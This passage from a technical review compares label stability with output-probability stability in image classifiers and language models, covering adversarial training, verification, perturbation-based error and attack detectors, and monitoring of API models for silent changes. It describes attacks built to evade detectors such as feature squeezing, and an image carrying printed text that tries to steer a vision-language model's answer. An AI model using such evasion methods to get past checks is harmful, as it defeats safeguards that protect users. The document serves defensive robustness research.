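| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The unstable run looks better on both measures that researchers normally check during training. Someone who chose between the two runs by PGD accuracy would pick the network that is about half as robust. Most of the extra failures came from AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, which suggests that the gradients were misleading.

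The risk depends heavily on the settings. With the same batch size and learning rate as in the table, all 10 runs were unstable at a penalty weight of 1, compared with 7 at a weight of 3 and none at a weight of 6. In the unstable run that Li and colleagues studied, training accuracy was at times higher on perturbed images than on the originals, which suggests the perturbations had stopped being harmful. They recommend checking for this during training and adding random noise to the images when it happens.

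AutoAttack detects these runs, but it misses some failures. *Auto-ART* cites a newer attack that found more failures than AutoAttack in 16 of 20 defended models.

### A test with proofs

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks for different robustness criteria and used the verifier Marabou to check how many test images met each one. A proof from a verifier rules out failures that an attack could miss. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and a set of German traffic signs. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.1.

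| Trained for | Clothing: standard robustness | Clothing: classification robustness | Signs: standard robustness | Signs: classification robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Strong classification robustness | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Standard robustness | 65.8% | 2.0% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 100.0% | 34.0% | 97.0% | 4.5% |

Training for standard robustness on the clothing images raised the share of images that met that criterion from 0.5% to 65.8%. The share with a provably stable and correct label rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, or one more image out of the 200 tested.

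The tolerance explains much of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that output stability doesn't bring label stability. Marabou can't handle softmax, so Casadio and colleagues measured changes in raw outputs, which they limited to between −100 and 100, and allowed each output to move by up to 10. The top class could fall by 10 while the runner-up rose by 10, so the label was guaranteed only when the top class led by more than 20. If we apply softmax to such outputs, a network could go from 99.995% confidence in one class to 99.995% in another and still pass. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about networks whose probabilities stay close.

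The result is also limited evidence about Lipschitz training, because the better labels may come from a stricter limit on the change in output rather than from the Lipschitz form. The Lipschitz constant was 10, so the training penalty aimed for a change of at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the edge of the perturbation set, a tenth of the tolerance for standard robustness.

Two smaller caveats are that the networks had only 30 hidden units, to keep the proofs manageable, and that classification robustness counts a stable wrong answer as a failure. The second probably explains only a small part of the gap on clothing images, because slightly larger networks with the same training classified about 88% of those images correctly.

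Training for stable labels didn't produce stable outputs either. The network trained for strong classification robustness met standard robustness on 1% of clothing images. Its target is a true-class probability of 0.52, which the output can meet while still changing considerably.

A more demanding label target produces more output stability. Adversarial training pushes the true class's probability towards 1 at every perturbed input. If it reached 0.95 throughout the perturbation set, no class's probability could vary by more than 0.05. Casadio and colleagues tested stability with PGD attacks instead of proofs and found that adversarial training improved both output stability and label stability more than the standard-robustness penalty did. It also lowered accuracy, from 92.4% to 83.5% on the traffic signs.

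### Output penalties in 2025 and 2026

Stability training and logit pairing are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use TRADES. Bartoldson and colleagues used it in 2024 for their best CIFAR-10 network. It is also a baseline in *Generalist++* (2025), alongside SCORE, and in *SORA* (2026).

Newer methods often modify the penalty. *RegMix* (2025) applies KL divergence in both directions between the outputs for two attacked versions of an image. *D2R* (2025) trains two networks together and combines KL with squared error, which Pang and colleagues had used instead of KL. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a method that beats TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 1.12 points in robust accuracy and 2.54 points in accuracy on unperturbed images.

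*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes large benefits to more training data and very good synthetic images, so some recent progress has little to do with the choice of penalty.

Researchers still compare these methods by label accuracy. *Generalist++* measures robustness by accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which compares its method with nine others from the previous five years, averages accuracy on unperturbed images and accuracy under AutoAttack into one score. Neither measure includes calibration or how far the probabilities move, although many of the methods penalize that distance in training. A researcher could add both with little extra work, since the attacked images and the network's outputs for them are already available.

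## Whether probability shifts reveal errors and attacks that labels miss

Unlike researchers testing a classifier against attacks, people who use one in practice usually don't know the true labels, so they can't count its errors. But they can perturb each input and measure how much the output probabilities change. A large change might reveal an error or an attack even when the predicted label stays the same. Each check requires running the classifier at least once more, so it is only worthwhile if it gives information that the confidence of the original prediction doesn't.

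### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used shifts in output probabilities to detect attacks. They simplified each image in ways that should hardly matter for a normal one, such as reducing the number of color levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. They then summed the absolute differences between the softmax outputs for the original and simplified images, which gives twice the total variation. When they used several simplifications, they took the largest sum as the image's score. They treated an image as attacked if its score exceeded a threshold set so that at most 5% of a sample of normal images would exceed it.

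Against a range of standard attacks, the best detectors caught 98.2% of the successful ones on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. They raised false alarms on 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of normal images, respectively.

Would counting label flips have worked as well? On MNIST, probably not. The threshold there was a total variation of about 0.0015, far too small to flip a confident prediction. For one attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts, reducing the images to black and white never restored the right label, but the change in output still exposed about 56% of the successful attacks. (Some of those images may have switched to a different wrong label.)

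On CIFAR-10, the detection threshold was a total variation of 0.57. An image that keeps its label after simplification can exceed this only if its top class has a probability below 0.43 before or after. The network's average confidence on normal images was above 92%, so the detector probably caught mostly images whose labels changed. A much lower threshold would have raised too many false alarms, because the simplifications also change the network's predictions on normal images. Median smoothing alone cut accuracy on these images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

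These attackers didn't know about the detector. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks that accounted for it, and fooled the classifier on every image they tried while staying under the detector's threshold. On CIFAR-10, simplifying their attacked images changed the classifier's outputs less, on average, than simplifying normal images did. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, found that stronger versions of standard attacks also got past the detector, with little visible distortion.

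Xu and colleagues replied that their final MNIST detector used a much lower threshold than the one He and colleagues had beaten. The same attack succeeded against this detector on 68% of images, but on only 1% when no pixel value could change by more than 0.3. They didn't repeat the test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the high thresholds let the largest probability shifts go undetected.

Other researchers applied the same idea to ordinary mistakes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, show pairs of images that a network classifies with equal confidence, one correctly and one wrongly. The output for the wrongly classified image varies far more when the images are blurred, mirrored or changed in contrast. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, measured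 the KL divergence between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. On ImageNet, this separated attacked images from normal ones almost perfectly when the attacker didn't know about the check. It was less effective at separating ordinary errors from correct predictions, so they trained a small extra network for that task, using the logits from several transformed versions of each image.

### The Decision Consistency Framework

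A few pairs of images can't show how often stability reveals an error that confidence misses. Kalita and Singh tested this in October 2026 with 201 evaluations. They applied six mild operations to each image: a 2-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability (LS) is the share of operations that leave the predicted label unchanged. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average absolute change in the top probability. The combined score gives them equal weight:

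$$\text{CS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{LS} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{CD}).$$

If a single operation had produced the change in input A, its label stability would be 1 and its confidence deviation 0.30, for a score of 0.85. Input B would have a label stability of 0 and a confidence deviation of 0, for a score of 0.50.

They used AUROC to measure how well each score separates correct predictions from errors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half, so a random score gives 0.5. The first group of networks in the table kept their ImageNet weights in every layer except the last, which was new.

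| Networks | Confidence | Label stability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.700 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.707 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.781 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed designs | 0.865 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 0.851 | 0.678 | 0.786 |

The original confidence performed best in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the combined score was 0.057 lower (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. In the other four groups, the combined score outperformed the original confidence in 9 of 153 runs.

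Recording probabilities as well as flips was still much better than recording flips alone, partly because mild operations rarely flip a label. Most images therefore tie at a label stability of 1, and only the change in confidence can separate them. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability was no better than guessing (0.508), while the combined score reached 0.692 and the logit margin of the original output reached 0.773.

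### Measures of the full output

Confidence deviation leaves out most of the output, so its failure is weak evidence against output-distribution invariance. Kalita and Singh therefore also computed the KL divergence between the full outputs for the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They don't report its score, but say it didn't beat confidence, which scored 0.920.

For the frozen convolutional networks, they replaced confidence deviation with total variation. This raised the combined score's AUROC from 0.819 to 0.828, still well below the 0.876 for plain confidence. Giving label stability half the weight in the combined score accounts for little of that gap. They also tried weights from 0 to 1, and the best one improved the AUROC by less than 0.001.

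The extra runs of the network are more useful for averaging. Averaging the predictions for mirrored and slightly shifted versions of each image gave a confidence that scored 0.939 on the CIFAR-10 networks, but only matched ordinary confidence on the thirteen mixed designs.

A consistency score can also miss a badly trained network. One network, whose last layer was trained for only 50 steps, was right 79% of the time but had an average confidence of 0.255. Its nearly uniform outputs barely changed, so it looked as stable as a fully trained network under every version of the score.

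### Why stability adds little to confidence

The logit-margin inequality implies that a label can flip only if the margin is small or the displacement of the logits is large. The original output already gives the margin, so the displacement is the only new information. It helps detect errors only if it differs between correct and wrong predictions that have the same original logits.

Kalita and Singh state this as a proposition. Let $z$ be the original logits. If the displacements are independent of correctness among images with the same $z$, then

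$$P(\text{correct} \mid z, \text{LS}, \text{CD}) = P(\text{correct} \mid z),$$

because LS and CD depend only on $z$ and the displacements. No score that also uses LS and CD can then beat the best score based on $z$ alone.

Suppose two images have a margin of 0.5, and the network classifies only one correctly. If blur tends to move their logits by similar amounts, their labels are about equally likely to flip, so we can't tell from a flip which one is misclassified. Flips and errors are still correlated across a dataset, because both are more common at small margins.

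To test this, they sorted images into ten groups by margin and checked whether displacement separated correct from wrong predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance. This explains the results on ordinary images well, but the proposition is weaker than it may seem because it compares stability with the best possible use of the logits, and confidence is only one such use.

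### What the certificate guarantees

The same inequality supports the label certificate described earlier, which compares an image's margin with the 950th smallest of 999 scaled displacements. The scaled displacement of a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it exceeds that threshold with a probability of at most 5%. A certified image's label can't change unless its displacement exceeds the threshold.

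Kalita and Singh ran the certificate 84 times. At the 5% level, it certified 23.2% of images, and 0.02% of all images were certified but had their predicted label flip. Certified predictions were correct 98.9% of the time, while uncertified predictions were correct 82.6% of the time. This difference comes from the margin, since an image must have a large margin to be certified.

The 5% limit applies to the share of all images that are certified and then flip, not to the flip rate among certified images. This matters when few images are certified. On CIFAR-10, frozen convolutional networks got certificates for only 1.2% of images, so the guarantee would have held even if all of those had flipped. For transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the certificate covered 63.5% of images, so the guarantee limits the flip rate among them much more tightly.

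### Noise and attacks

The redundancy argument fails if something has distorted the original output. Noise in an image often makes a network confidently wrong, and blurring removes some of that noise. A prediction that changes after blurring may therefore have depended on the noise.

Kalita and Singh found this pattern on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The combined score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC under four kinds of noise, but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images. They also trained a model to combine stability with confidence. Under noise, this added 0.13 when the training data included labelled examples of the same corruption, but 0.002 when it covered only other families of corruption. A company would therefore need to know what kind of corruption affected its images before the check became useful.

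Attackers deliberately distort confidence. The next table shows how well each score separated normal images from images altered by a PGD attack that was not designed to evade the check. Higher values mean that normal images looked more trustworthy than attacked ones.

| Score | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
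| Combined score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Stability of the last hidden layer | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At 2/255, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.83 and confidence only 0.37, as predicted before the experiment. Confidence fell below 0.5 because the attack made wrong predictions more confident than normal ones. The comparison is less impressive for larger attacks, where an AUROC of 0.023 means that attacked images almost always had higher confidence. A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would therefore have scored 0.977, beating every score in the table. At 2/255 that detector would score only 0.63, so the stability check does have an advantage there.

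Label flips alone provided most of the detection performance. Adding confidence changes raised the AUROC by 0.07 at 2/255, but by less than 0.02 at 8/255. The best stability check measured how far the network's last hidden-layer activations moved under the six operations, without using labels or probabilities.

### An attacker who knows about the check

Kalita and Singh then gave the attack a second goal, keeping the new prediction stable under the six operations. They varied the weight on that goal and tested four networks.

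| Limit | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

They conclude that an attacker can fool the network or stay stable, but rarely both. The rows with a weight of 5 fit this conclusion, although their very low AUROC mostly reflects failed attacks, since over 90% of the images kept their original label. The rows with a weight of 1 are more worrying because, at 8/255, the attack changed 86% of labels while detection AUROC fell to 0.67. A detector at that level would miss many attacks or raise many false alarms.

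The attack used a single objective and 20 steps, and Kalita and Singh do not claim that the check would withstand a stronger attack. The history of feature squeezing suggests that it might not.

### Wrong answers that stay stable

No perturbation check can find an error if the wrong answer is as stable as a right one. Kalita and Singh found many such errors on OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans in four classes. The frozen networks were right 57% to 66% of the time but kept their label under 91% to 94% of the operations.

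Part of the cause was class imbalance in the training data. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen (deposits under the retina), but a quarter of the test scans did. One network recognized 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for the rest were as stable as any others. Correcting the outputs for the true class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and average consistency.

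Removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training set reproduced the problem. The network then recognized birds and cats 9% of the time, but gave the same answers for them under 82% of the operations. Both invariance criteria would accept most of these answers.

### Hidden instability in vision-language models

The last hidden layer was the best place to look for attacks, so a model's internal state may also be worth checking when its answers don't change. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) did this for vision-language models in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. Their main example is Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about images. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

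| Perturbation | Perturbed images with a new answer | Images with at least one new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Rescaling | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rescaling with padding | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Text naming another option | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty text box | 4.3% | 4.4% |
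| Any of these | 7.9% | 37.6% |

An image counts toward the 37.6% if any of its more than twenty versions changed the answer, so that figure is much closer to a worst case than the 7.9% average. Some of the perturbations also aren't harmless. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that a 30-degree rotation can change the right answer to a question about where things are. The most disruptive perturbation printed "Answer is B" or similar on the image, always naming an option the model hadn't chosen. They describe this as an attempt to give the model instructions through the image. An empty box covering the same area had less than a quarter of the effect.

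Larger models weren't more stable. Qwen3-VL-4B was more accurate than the 2B version (65.4% against 61.7%), but its answer changed at least once for 47.6% of images. For Google's Gemma 3, that share rose from 47.1% with the 4B model to 67.1% with the 12B model.

Wani and colleagues measured internal change by comparing the model's last-layer states for an image and its perturbed version. They divided the distance between the two states by the typical distance between unrelated images. Shifts, crops and rotations moved the state by 4% to 9% of that typical distance, while text naming an option moved it by 78%. They conclude that a model can keep its answer while its internal state moves close to where unrelated images lie.

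The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It is an average over all the images with text, including the 19% whose answer changed. The spread is larger than that average, so a minority of images may account for much of it. The figure also comes from answers the model wrote in its own words, and a different wording changes the state too. For Gemma 3, the same measure gives only about 18% to 21%.

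### What happened to the margins

A shrinking margin would be better evidence of hidden instability, because it directly measures how much closer a different answer has come. Wani and colleagues define the margin as the difference in log-probability between the chosen option and the runner-up. When they added random noise to images or removed fine or coarse detail, the margin shrank steadily before the answer changed. But they show this only for a few example images. They give no average margin for shifts, crops or rotations, so we can't tell from the study how often an unchanged answer had come close to changing.

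They do report an average margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", for yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. When a perturbation changed a wrong "yes" to "no", the margin averaged about −0.96, which makes "no" roughly 2.6 times as probable as "yes". Label invariance counts these flips as failures even though they corrected errors.

### Is internal drift a robustness failure?

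Under either invariance criterion, internal drift isn't a failure if the output stays the same. Such harmless drift is to be expected. If a network's last hidden layer has 512 numbers and a linear step turns them into 10 logits, the hidden numbers can move far in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit.

Some drift is desirable. A model that can read should represent the words "Answer is B" when they appear in an image, since the next question might ask what the text says. A model whose internal state stayed fixed would be worse at answering that question.

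The best argument for taking drift seriously is that other systems may use the internal state. The confidence gate that Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked did so. Drift can also be a useful warning sign. In Kalita and Singh's tests, it detected attacks better than the combined score did at every limit, but it didn't beat confidence at finding ordinary errors.

Wani and colleagues also suggest that drift may predict flips under additional perturbations, which is plausible but untested. To test it, one could take images whose label survived a first perturbation, group them by their remaining margin, and check whether the images in each group with more drift in the hidden layers flip more often under a second perturbation. If they don't, drift gives no warning beyond what the margin provides, and anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute the margin without access to the hidden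 layers.

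## Detecting changes to a model whose answers stay the same

A classifier's output for the same input can also change because someone has changed the model. A company might compress the model to save memory, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), or replace it without telling its customers. Anyone who relied on the old behavior can check for changes in the labels or in the probabilities.

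Most research on detecting such changes concerns language models. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Each possible next token is a class, and the most probable one is the predicted label. For a given prompt, $p$ is the original model's output distribution and $q$ is the changed model's. Label invariance requires both models to have the same top token on every prompt tested, and output-distribution invariance requires $d(p, q) \le \delta$. The margin inequality, which relates label changes to total variation, applies to two models as it does to two inputs.

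### Accuracy, answers and probabilities

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If a change to the model makes 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy is still 70%, but 20 answers have changed. Even if no answer changes, the model's confidence may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.55 on every question. And even if all the probabilities on these 100 questions stay the same, the model may behave differently on other questions, for example because an attacker has trained it to respond to a secret phrase.

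Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. They studied quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven sets of questions, accuracy differed from the original model's by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

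The gains nearly cancel the losses because a model's top option has a smaller lead when it is wrong. This offsets the fact that a multiple-choice question has several wrong options and only one right one. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, the top option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, about 33 right answers become wrong and 46 wrong answers change. If half of those 46 become right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

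Changes for better and worse can cancel almost completely in a model's total score. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a Cloudflare model that chooses among listed options. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version got only six fewer right than the original, although 436 answers had become worse and 430 had become better.

A model's probabilities can change greatly while its answers stay almost the same. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a small model that gives a probability to each listed option. Deleting its top six layers changed 0.9% of its answers on the kinds of question it was trained for, but raised its expected calibration error from 5.9% to 39.2%. A hospital that used the model's confidence to decide which cases to refer could no longer use its old threshold. Fitting a single temperature reduced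 the error to 3.6% without changing any answers.

The answers looked stable partly because the questions resembled Laya's training data. On 800 questions from public exams, which were unlike anything in that data, the same deletion changed 9.1% of answers.

### How many answers a shift in probability changes

Felicio measured how shifts in probability translate into changed labels. The study compared 19 language models with 802 altered copies, made in nine ways that included quantization, removing individual weights, deleting layers and adding random noise. The original and the copy read the same text at every step, so one changed token couldn't affect later comparisons.

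The share of top tokens that changed was close to the mean total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. If the mean total variation is 0.02, about 2% of the top tokens have probably changed.

The margin inequality is too loose to predict this, since the copies reached a median of only 16% of the limit it sets. A rough calculation explains the ratio better. Suppose only two tokens compete at each step, the original model's logit gap between them is $g$, and compression shifts that gap by a small random amount $\Delta$ that is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose also that gaps are spread evenly, with a share $\rho$ of steps in each unit of gap. The label flips if the shift is towards the other token and larger than the gap, so

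$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|.$$

With two tokens, a small shift moves $s(g)\,|\Delta|$ of probability, where $s(g)$ is the product of the two probabilities. The area under $s(g)$ from zero upwards is exactly one half, which gives

$$\text{mean total variation} \approx \rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta| \int_0^\infty s(g)\,dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|.$$

The two quantities are equal under these assumptions. Real models violate the assumptions in two ways, and the effects roughly cancel. Small gaps are more common than large ones, which causes more flips, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which increases total variation.

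### Why averaged KL divergence misranks models

Reports on compressed models usually give KL divergence averaged over tokens. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence.

| Pairs compared | Misranked by KL | Misranked by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
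| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence works well for comparing two compressed copies of one model on one text. It misleads when someone compares figures from separate reports.

Averaging KL can mislead because KL is quadratic in a small shift, so a few large shifts can dominate the mean. If copy A has a divergence of 0.10 nats at one token in ten and none elsewhere, while copy B has 0.005 nats at every token, the mean KL is 0.010 for A and 0.005 for B, so A looks twice as bad. In Felicio's data, mean total variation was about 0.48 times the mean of the square roots of the tokens' KL divergences. By that ratio, mean total variation is about 0.015 for A and 0.034 for B, so B probably changes more than twice as many answers.

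This happens with real texts. In solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, as in A. Ordinary prose is more like B. Taking the square root of each token's KL before averaging would remove most of the problem, so the averaging is more to blame than KL itself.

The relation between flips and total variation also has limits. Felicio registered predictions before testing it on computer code. The relation held for eight models from the main study, with ratios from 0.98 to 1.05. It failed mildly among three new models, where the ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on code and to 0.987 for Granite, just below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used each new model's results on one text to predict its flips on another, the median error was 10% to 16% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL.

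Khan and Tiwari found larger departures with Laya. The ratio was 0.92 when they rounded the weights, but total variation did not track flips when they deleted layers. The median ratio was 1.75 on the unfamiliar exam questions, where Laya was close to guessing and so probably had many near ties. Felicio didn't test fine-tuning, which could easily break the relation too because it may shift probabilities in a consistent direction instead of at random.

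Neither KL divergence nor flip rate shows whether a change harmed the model. Felicio altered two copies of one model in different ways that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### What an average leaves out

A mean total variation of 0.01 can arise if the output distribution shifts by 0.01 on every prompt, or if it shifts by 0.50 on one prompt in fifty and not at all on the rest. In the first case, no answer that leads the next most likely answer by more than 0.02 can change. In the second, a customer whose prompts resemble the affected ones may find the model useless. A requirement on each prompt's total variation, rather than on the mean, separates these cases.

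One could instead use the shift on a single question as a warning that the model's answer may be wrong. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this with a small model whose 8-bit version changed 5.0% of answers but was almost as accurate as the original (49.5% against 49.6%). They ran each question through the 8-bit version and a more heavily compressed one, and used the disagreement between the two to predict errors. This disagreement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit version's own output, which needs no second run.

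This resembles what Kalita and Singh found for small changes to images, probably because compression also mostly flips answers that were already close. Rerunning the 8-bit version with the answer options in a different order did better, with an AUROC of 0.732. So a second run can add information, depending on what changes between the runs.

### Probabilities change even when the weights don't

Customers who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights. They can save its outputs and compare them with later ones, but the outputs vary even if the model hasn't changed. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the serving software and how many requests the server processes together.

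Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this for Clef and a smaller version, Clef-flash, on 2,400 questions. The table shows how many answers changed and what share of outputs stayed identical to the last digit.

| Change | Clef-flash: answers changed | Clef-flash: identical outputs | Clef: answers changed | Clef: identical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the vLLM server | 0 | 93.7% | 4 | 6.7% |
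| Processing 8 requests together instead of 1 | 8 | 7.2% | 15 | 2.6% |
| Switching the serving software to vLLM | 8 | 6.3% | 13 | 2.1% |
| 8-bit weights (FP8) | 51 | 0.1% | 39 | 0.0% |
| 4-bit weights (NVFP4) | 139 | 0.0% | 136 | 0.0% |

Restarting the server with identical settings changed at least one digit in more than 93% of Clef's outputs. A test for exact output-distribution invariance would have raised a false alarm. A test for exact label invariance would have raised one too, because the restart changed four answers. Both criteria therefore need a tolerance, and the natural way to choose one is to measure how much the outputs vary when the weights stay the same.

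Even then, harmless variation can be as large as the effect of mild compression. Restarting the 4-bit versions changed 20 and 22 answers. Another 8-bit format, Q8_0, differed from the full-precision model on 21 and 25. (Restarts of a different serving program, llama.cpp, changed nothing at all, so this noise is avoidable.)

The effect can be much larger when a model writes long answers, since one different token can alter everything after it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights in several serving programs and always took the most probable token. One model scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems in one program and 61.9% in another. Rounding doesn't explain all of this difference, because some programs also process the logits differently by default. Up to the first token that differed, the probabilities most programs gave the top token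 typically agreed to within about 1%.

### Log-probability tracking

A statistical test can allow for this noise. Some companies return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them as follows:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output each time, and save the log-probabilities.
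2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each batch of responses, and compute the mean absolute difference between the two batches,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lvert \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \big\rvert,$$

where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens.

4. Mix all the responses together, split them at random into two batches many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference of at least $S$.

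If random splits of the pooled responses rarely give a difference as large as the observed one, noise is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a token's log-probability averages −1.20 in the old batch and −1.26 in the new one. If single responses vary by 0.30, random splits will often produce a gap of 0.06, but if they vary by only 0.01, a split will do so only if it nearly restores the original batches.

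To test the method, the researchers made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five open models, through fine-tuning, removing weights and adding noise. They compared the method with two tests based on the text a model returns. One checks the answers to 100 algebra questions, and the other compares the wording of 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

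| Test | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The tests differ greatly in cost. Log-probability tracking has only a small overall advantage in AUROC over the algebra questions, and the 95% intervals overlap, but it is clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed about 6% and the wording test 50%. It also detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example. All three tests had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. One LoRA step changed a model's weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary fine-tuning step.

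They also tracked 189 live endpoints (each is one model as offered by one company) every hour for over four months, and flagged 37 likely changes. None of these has a confirmed cause. They asked companies about suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The test also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Chauvin and colleagues think companies should disclose either kind of change, but a customer who cares only about the weights would count some of these alarms as false.

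### Label tests that use near ties

The text-based tests in that comparison used ordinary prompts, on which a small change to a model seldom changes its answer. Someone who can see only labels can choose better prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities.

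They prove that border inputs become extremely sensitive at low temperature. The case of two tokens shows why. Companies usually let customers set the temperature $T$ at which the model picks its next token at random. If the top token then has probability $p$, the amount that one sampled token reveals about a small change in the logit gap is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}.$$

At a tie, $p$ is one half at every temperature, so this quantity rises from 0.25 at $T = 1$ to 25 at $T = 0.1$. With a logit gap of 1, the same drop in temperature pushes $p$ towards 1, and the quantity falls from 0.20 to 0.005. As the temperature approaches zero, tied prompts become arbitrarily informative about small changes, and all other prompts become useless for detecting them.

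Exact ties between a model's top tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and serving noise produce enough of them for the method to work. It sends short prompts three times each at temperature zero, where a model should always return the same token, and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. Later it sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones for each prompt. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model returns the same token every time.

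On an expanded set of altered models, the border-input test reached an AUROC of about 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-based test reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The border-input test reached 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. It costs more than log-probability tracking and is slightly less accurate, but it works on many more endpoints. When up to 2,000 prompts were tried on each of 131 live endpoints, 76% of the endpoints had at least one border input that was cheap to use. In the earlier study, only 23% of endpoints returned log-probabilities.

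They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One company's public change log confirmed one of them, a switch to an entirely different model.

This is a good reply to the claim that labels are too coarse to reveal small changes. But the test measures the total variation between token frequencies before and after, so it uses repeated labels to estimate probabilities that the company doesn't reveal, which isn't the usual form of label invariance. A border input is also an extreme version of input B. If the first token after a meaningless prompt changes from one tied option to the other, the model has probably changed, but every answer that customers care about may be the same.

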